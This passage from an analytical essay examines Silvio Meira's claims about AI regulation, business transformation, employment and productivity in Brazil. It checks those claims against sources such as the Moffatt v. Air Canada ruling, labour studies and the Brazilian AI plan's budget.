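Meira doesn't appear to have taken a public position on the bill. He and Primo Braga don't mention it in the survey, although the Senate was considering it when they wrote. Its risk levels fit his general principles, but almost any AI law would fit them too.

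The harder questions are about which regulator decides. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota técnica Sistema nacional de governança e regulação de IA* (November 2025) examined how the bill would divide power between a central AI authority and the existing regulators of each sector. One difficulty is that the central authority would cover whatever no other regulator covers, while a further proposal would let it set general standards that the others must follow. Another is how to limit regulators' discretion to give people legal certainty, which is in tension with the flexibility Meira wants. If a bank uses AI to refuse loans, for example, the banking regulator and the AI authority might disagree about how much the bank must explain to the customer. Meira's principles don't specify which of them should make the final decision.

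## What does he expect AI to do to companies, jobs and Brazil?

In the Brazil Journal interview, Meira tells companies to rebuild their business around AI and keep their staff, and he expects those that don't rebuild to disappear. A few months later, his survey with Primo Braga cited an estimate that Brazil would have a net loss of 2.6 million jobs between 2023 and 2027. That estimate is hard to reconcile with his claim in the interview that AI did not come to replace people.

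### Starting again

Meira warns companies not to take existing processes and "artificialize them". He saw some companies make the same mistake in the last 25 years when they put "a digital coat" on an old business model and went bankrupt, because the coat sometimes only made the model more expensive to run. He wants managers to ask what their business would look like if they designed it today.

He cites transport as proof, saying that "zero" makers of horse-drawn carriages and buses went on to build successful motor vehicles. They saw that the engine was noisy, broke down and needed petrol stations, while newcomers fixed those faults one by one over about 30 years.

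The figure of zero is wrong, because Studebaker, one of the largest American wagon makers, sold its first car in 1902 and stayed in the car business until the 1960s. Most carriage makers did disappear, so the warning still holds, but Studebaker didn't start from nothing. It kept selling wagons alongside its cars for almost two decades.

Meira's own success story, the retailer Magazine Luiza, looks similar. He is on its board and says that it "rewrote everything from scratch" from 2011 and is now 50 times larger. He doesn't say what he is measuring, and its sales grew less than tenfold. Garcia and colleagues also describe a more gradual method, which Meira calls transforming "from the edge". The company set up a laboratory, Luizalabs, where failure couldn't threaten the core business's revenue, and for years judged it mainly by whether it tried things, made mistakes and found new possibilities.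 All the company's sales ran through the lab's technology only later. The gradual method is better advice than starting from scratch, because a company can follow it before it knows what AI will do well.

It is also closer to what Meira sees on his boards. The responsible companies, he says, are experimenting cautiously and checking whether AI solves a problem without creating another, whether it is faster, and what it costs. He warns that companies planning to look again in three years won't understand the competition by then. Waiting does have advantages, since latecomers can learn from others' mistakes and buy better models for less, but a company that runs a small experiment now keeps most of them.

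### Markets of one, and who should pay per token

Meira expects companies to treat each customer as a separate market. Today a company might group him with other professors of his age in his neighbourhood of Recife. If the company had enough information about him, and an AI system that kept its conversation with him consistent, it could have a "Silvio Meira category" and offer him a service that none of those professors gets.

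This would be convenient for a customer whose bank remembers what he asked last month. But the bank could use the same information to work out the highest price he would accept, and a customer who is a market of one can't easily find out what his neighbour pays. Meira doesn't raise this in the interview, though the 2023 e-book says companies should protect privacy.

Meira says a small company is "an idiot" if it doesn't use AI in the public cloud, on computers rented from a provider, because the provider takes care of training, configuration and security. He says the same of a large company that does use the public cloud, because it pays for every token the system reads or writes and gives up the chance to sell such services to smaller companies.

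The cost argument is sound but incomplete. Suppose a bank would spend 400,000 reais a month on its own machines and specialists, plus 4 reais in running costs for every million tokens, while a provider charges 20 reais per million. The bank saves 16 reais on each million, so its own system pays off above 25 billion tokens a month. If the provider then halves its price, the threshold rises to about 67 billion. The choice therefore depends on how much a company uses AI and where prices are going, and a company's size is only a rough guide to its usage. Most of the strongest models are also available only as paid services, so a bank that uses its own machines may have to accept a weaker model.

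Meira and Primo Braga are less critical of small companies. They list training, money and infrastructure as the obstacles to AI for small, low-technology businesses.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Meira uses the example of Air Canada to show what happens when a company treats AI like ordinary software. In his version, the airline put an AI chatbot online to replace front-line staff and cut the cost of 24-hour service. The chatbot made up a refund policy, a customer demanded the refund, and Air Canada blamed a system error in court. The court rejected that excuse and made the airline pay.

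The ruling, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), supports only part of this. It came from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's date, but linked to a page that said they could not. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, applied in time, and got no refund.

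The ruling records no claim of a system error. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

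The larger problem for Meira is that the chatbot may not have been the kind of AI he means. Moffatt used it 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the airline told the tribunal nothing about how it worked. *A Word of Caution*, a note by the law firm McMillan, points out that the decision doesn't make clear whether the chatbot used AI at all. Its answer was tidily worded and included a link, and could easily have been text that an employee wrote and nobody updated.

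Meira is still right that a company is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers. But Rivers wrote that it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or a static web page, so the case can't show that Air Canada failed to grasp how AI differs from older software. Meira's own legal agent, which invented a passage of the Constitution, is a better example.

### Ten times the market

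Meira's advice on jobs follows from his view of AI as an addition to human intelligence. "If I can get each person to work for ten," he says, "I have to go after 10 times more market – and not fire." He adds that a company dismissing its call centre staff will have to hire technicians to run the AI that replaces them.

Whether employees keep their jobs depends on how much demand grows as prices fall. If a company's only cost is wages and it passes every saving on to its customers, its prices fall by 90% when each employee does the work of ten. If customers still spend the same total as before, the company sells ten times as much and everybody keeps their job. Economists call this a price elasticity of 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, sales volume only triples, and the company needs about a third of its staff. At 1.5, sales volume grows more than thirtyfold and the company has to hire.

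Most companies have costs other than wages, which makes Meira's target harder to reach. If wages are half the total, the same tenfold gain lowers unit cost by just 45%. At an elasticity of 1, sales would grow by about 80%, and 18% of the staff could do the work.

An ambitious company can avoid this by taking customers from its rivals, which is presumably what Meira has in mind when he advises a board. That can't work for a whole industry. If every bank follows his advice, some will shrink unless people want ten times as much banking. Call centres are an especially hard case, because customers don't want to make ten times as many calls about problems such as late parcels.

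Tenfold was also far above what researchers had measured. The survey cites GitHub's finding that programmers finished a task 55% faster with its AI assistant. It also cites a study of customer service agents by Brynjolfsson, Raymond and Li, the 2023 version of which found an average productivity gain of 14%. Those were early tools, and models that complete whole projects by themselves could bring much larger gains, but they also make it easier for companies to do without employees.

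Meira seems to see this, since he says that if companies merely substitute AI for staff, "the CEO himself may be replaced at some point." This is a clever warning to executives, but in making it he concedes that AI could do even a chief executive's job. His claim that AI did not come to replace people is therefore best read as advice to companies. An owner who can earn more by cutting staff needs a better reason not to. Meira's reason is that the company can grow instead, but that holds only where there is enough demand.

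### Radiologists, teachers and drivers

In the e-book, Meira and colleagues quote a saying that AI won't replace radiologists, but radiologists who use AI will replace those who don't. They take this as a sign that AI supports professionals. Read literally, the saying means that some radiologists will lose their jobs to others. How many will lose them again depends on demand. Meira's case is stronger here, because cheaper and faster scans can lead doctors to order more.

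Not all the evidence in his texts favours partnership. The e-book says that AI matches or beats specialists at some diagnoses, such as pneumonia on chest X-rays, and the survey cites a Google system that detected breast cancer more accurately than radiologists did. Where a machine is better alone, a hospital needs another reason to keep a doctor involved, such as to take responsibility for the result or to catch the machine's rare mistakes.

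The e-book's opening chapters cover education at greater length than any other sector. The discussion starts from a late-2021 survey of 19,504 people in 28 countries, in which education was the area people most expected AI to change within three to five years. The authors expect AI to adapt lessons to each pupil, spot difficulties almost as they arise, and take over records, timetables and attendance. Teachers would have more time for encouragement, creativity and social skills, which the authors think need a person, and would also help develop the systems.

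A school can't go looking for ten times as many pupils, so the gain would have to come as better teaching. Whoever controls the budget would decide whether it does, since a ministry could instead use the saved hours to give each teacher a larger class. The chapter, published in May 2023, also overlooks the problem schools already had with pupils getting ChatGPT to write their homework.

Meira thinks some manual workers are safer. In the interview he says factory workers are very hard to replace, and he gives as examples drivers in New Delhi and on the outskirts of Recife, Rio de Janeiro and São Paulo. Their surroundings keep changing and are hard to describe in code, whereas in Germany every traffic sign has the same size and height.

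The reason applies much better to drivers than to factory workers, because engineers design factories to be predictable and have been filling them with robots for decades. The reason is also hard to reconcile with the e-book, which says that people shouldn't focus on routine and manual tasks because "we have machines for that".

Meira has been right so far about drivers in Recife, but traffic is a smaller obstacle than he suggests. By 2025, Waymo and Baidu were carrying paying passengers without a driver in San Francisco and Wuhan, where traffic is little like that of the German countryside. Low wages may protect Recife's drivers for longer than traffic does, because a driverless car costs about the same to buy anywhere but saves far less where drivers earn little.

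Meira has since discussed two more professions in TDS.company's *the impact of artificial intelligence on software engineering* and *The Red Swan of AI in Consulting*.

### What has happened to jobs

Early evidence on how AI affects work in Brazil is mixed. In *Inteligência artificial generativa e mercado de trabalho no Brasil*, a study for the economics institute of the Fundação Getulio Vargas, Daniel Duque estimates that generative AI affects 30 million workers. He finds lower employment and income, concentrated among people aged 18 to 29, and thinks AI is taking over tasks in entry-level jobs.

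PwC's *Dois futuros para os empregos na era da IA* (2026) seems to fit Meira's expectations much better. In Brazil, the companies most exposed to AI increased their workforce by 52%, against 36% for the least exposed, and raised wages by 24%, against 17%. One would expect these results if productive companies went after a bigger market. But they don't show that AI caused the growth, since companies that were already expanding may be in the industries where AI is most useful. Some of their new customers may also have come from rivals that cut jobs. PwC sells advice on AI, which gives it a commercial interest in favorable findings.

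Both findings can be true, because a growing company can hire more people overall but fewer beginners. PwC itself reports that AI is reshaping junior roles. Hiring fewer beginners would be a problem for the idea of AI as an extension of human expertise, since people mostly acquire that expertise in junior jobs. It would also be odd, because the customer service study in Meira's survey found the largest gains among the least skilled agents. Employers may hire fewer beginners even if AI helps beginners catch up.

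Nazareno, Garnitskiy and Lima (2026), who advise Brazil's Chamber of Deputies, treat AI replacing workers and AI complementing them as competing accounts, and see AI as the latest of many technologies that have rearranged work. Meira and Primo Braga are closer to this view than to the one in the interview. They note one argument that AI could help rebuild the middle class by letting more people do work that only an elite can do now, and another that it could eliminate many mid-level jobs. They want social protection and help for people who have to change careers, which would be unnecessary if companies could always grow instead of firing people.

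### 18% or 0.66%

The survey gives two very different estimates of how much AI will raise productivity in ten years. The optimistic one comes from the economists Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. Cognitive work makes up about 60% of the value that modern economies add, so if AI makes those workers 30% more productive, the whole economy gains 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%. The other estimate, from Daron Acemoglu, is 0.66%.

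Acemoglu's sum has the same form. He multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on each, roughly 4.6% by 14.4%. His saving is about half as large as the optimists' 30%, but his share is thirteen times smaller than their 60%, and that accounts for most of the gap. He starts from the fifth or so of tasks that AI could do and assumes that companies will find it profitable to automate less than a quarter of those within the decade. (The two results aren't strictly comparable, because his is for total factor productivity, which counts capital as well as labour.)

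Since 2024, AI has become able to do far more tasks than Acemoglu allowed for, so his 0.66% now looks too low. The 18% could still be too high, because it depends on practically all cognitive workers benefiting, including those whose employers are slow to change. Meira and Primo Braga don't choose between the two. For Brazil, however, they cite only an optimistic estimate from the consultancy Accenture that labour productivity could be up to 40% higher by 2035.

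### 2.6 million jobs

The survey's job figures are also borrowed, and they are less specific to AI than it suggests. It says that 83 million jobs will disappear worldwide and 69 million will appear between 2023 and 2027, and it attributes the losses to a technological revolution centred on AI and big data. The numbers match the World Economic Forum's 2023 jobs report, which covered 673 million jobs. But the Forum had asked employers about everything they expected to affect hiring, including slow economic growth and the shift to green energy.

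Its 2025 report forecast a net gain of 78 million jobs by 2030 instead of a net loss, with employers expecting 170 million new jobs and 92 million lost ones. AI and information processing accounted for 11 million of the gains and 9 million of the losses. The two reports cover different numbers of jobs, so their figures can't be subtracted from each other, but a forecast that changes this much in two years is a weak basis for policy.

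The figure of 2.6 million for Brazil comes from work with the Forum by Arruda, Tadeu and Costa at Fundação Dom Cabral, which also published the survey. Where the loss first appears in the survey, digitalisation and automation make "a significant contribution" to it, but a few pages later they are described as the cause. So far the loss hasn't shown up in total employment, which rose from about 98 million people in early 2023 to about 103 million in late 2025, according to the national statistics agency. Automation may still have destroyed jobs that growth elsewhere replaced, and the total doesn't show how Duque's young workers are doing.

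### Fewer than 1,000 chips

The survey estimates that Brazil has fewer than 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips or equivalents, the processors on which companies train and run large models, against hundreds of thousands in the United States. The figure is Meira's own, cited as "Meira, 2024", which could be either of two works. The survey doesn't explain how he arrived at it, so it is better as an indication of scale than as a count.

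The survey also mentions that Meta was spending US$10.5 billion on H100s. At about US$30,000 each, that would buy 350,000, at least 350 times Meira's estimate for all of Brazil. Brazil's shortage of chips also makes his advice to large companies hard to follow. One bank can run a model on a few dozen chips, but the country's banks, retailers and universities can't all do so with so few.

The government's answer is the PBIA, the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan for 2024 to 2028, with a budget of 23.03 billion reais.

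| Part of the plan | Billion reais | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI for business innovation | 13.79 | 60% |
| Infrastructure and development | 5.79 | 25% |
| Public services | 1.76 | 8% |
| Education and training | 1.15 | 5% |
| Regulation and governance | 0.10 | 0.4% |
| Projects for immediate effect | 0.44 | 2% |

Meira and Primo Braga call the plan a significant step in the right direction. They like its range, and think a supercomputer and Brazilian-designed processors could make the country less dependent on foreign technology. They doubt the funding will last, given the state of the budget, and say nobody has yet shown that the retraining will work. They recommend an oversight committee with clear performance indicators, and a focus on agriculture, renewable energy and financial technology, where Brazil is already strong. They also suggest that organisations use a scale of AI capability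 that Meira designed.

Their praise is generous for a plan of this size. Its five-year budget was worth a little over US$4 billion at the exchange rate of the time, less than half of what Meta was spending on chips. Brazil can't win a spending contest, so their most useful recommendation is probably to focus on a few strong sectors. They also point out that Brazil has spent around 1% of GDP on research and development for a decade, while South Korea spends more than 4%, and the plan is too small to change that.

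The survey's concern about jobs also fits poorly with its approval of the budget. The plan's training money would come to about 440 reais for each of the 2.6 million people in the job forecast, and it is also supposed to pay for schools and universities. The government published the final version of the plan only in 2025, after the first of its five years had ended.
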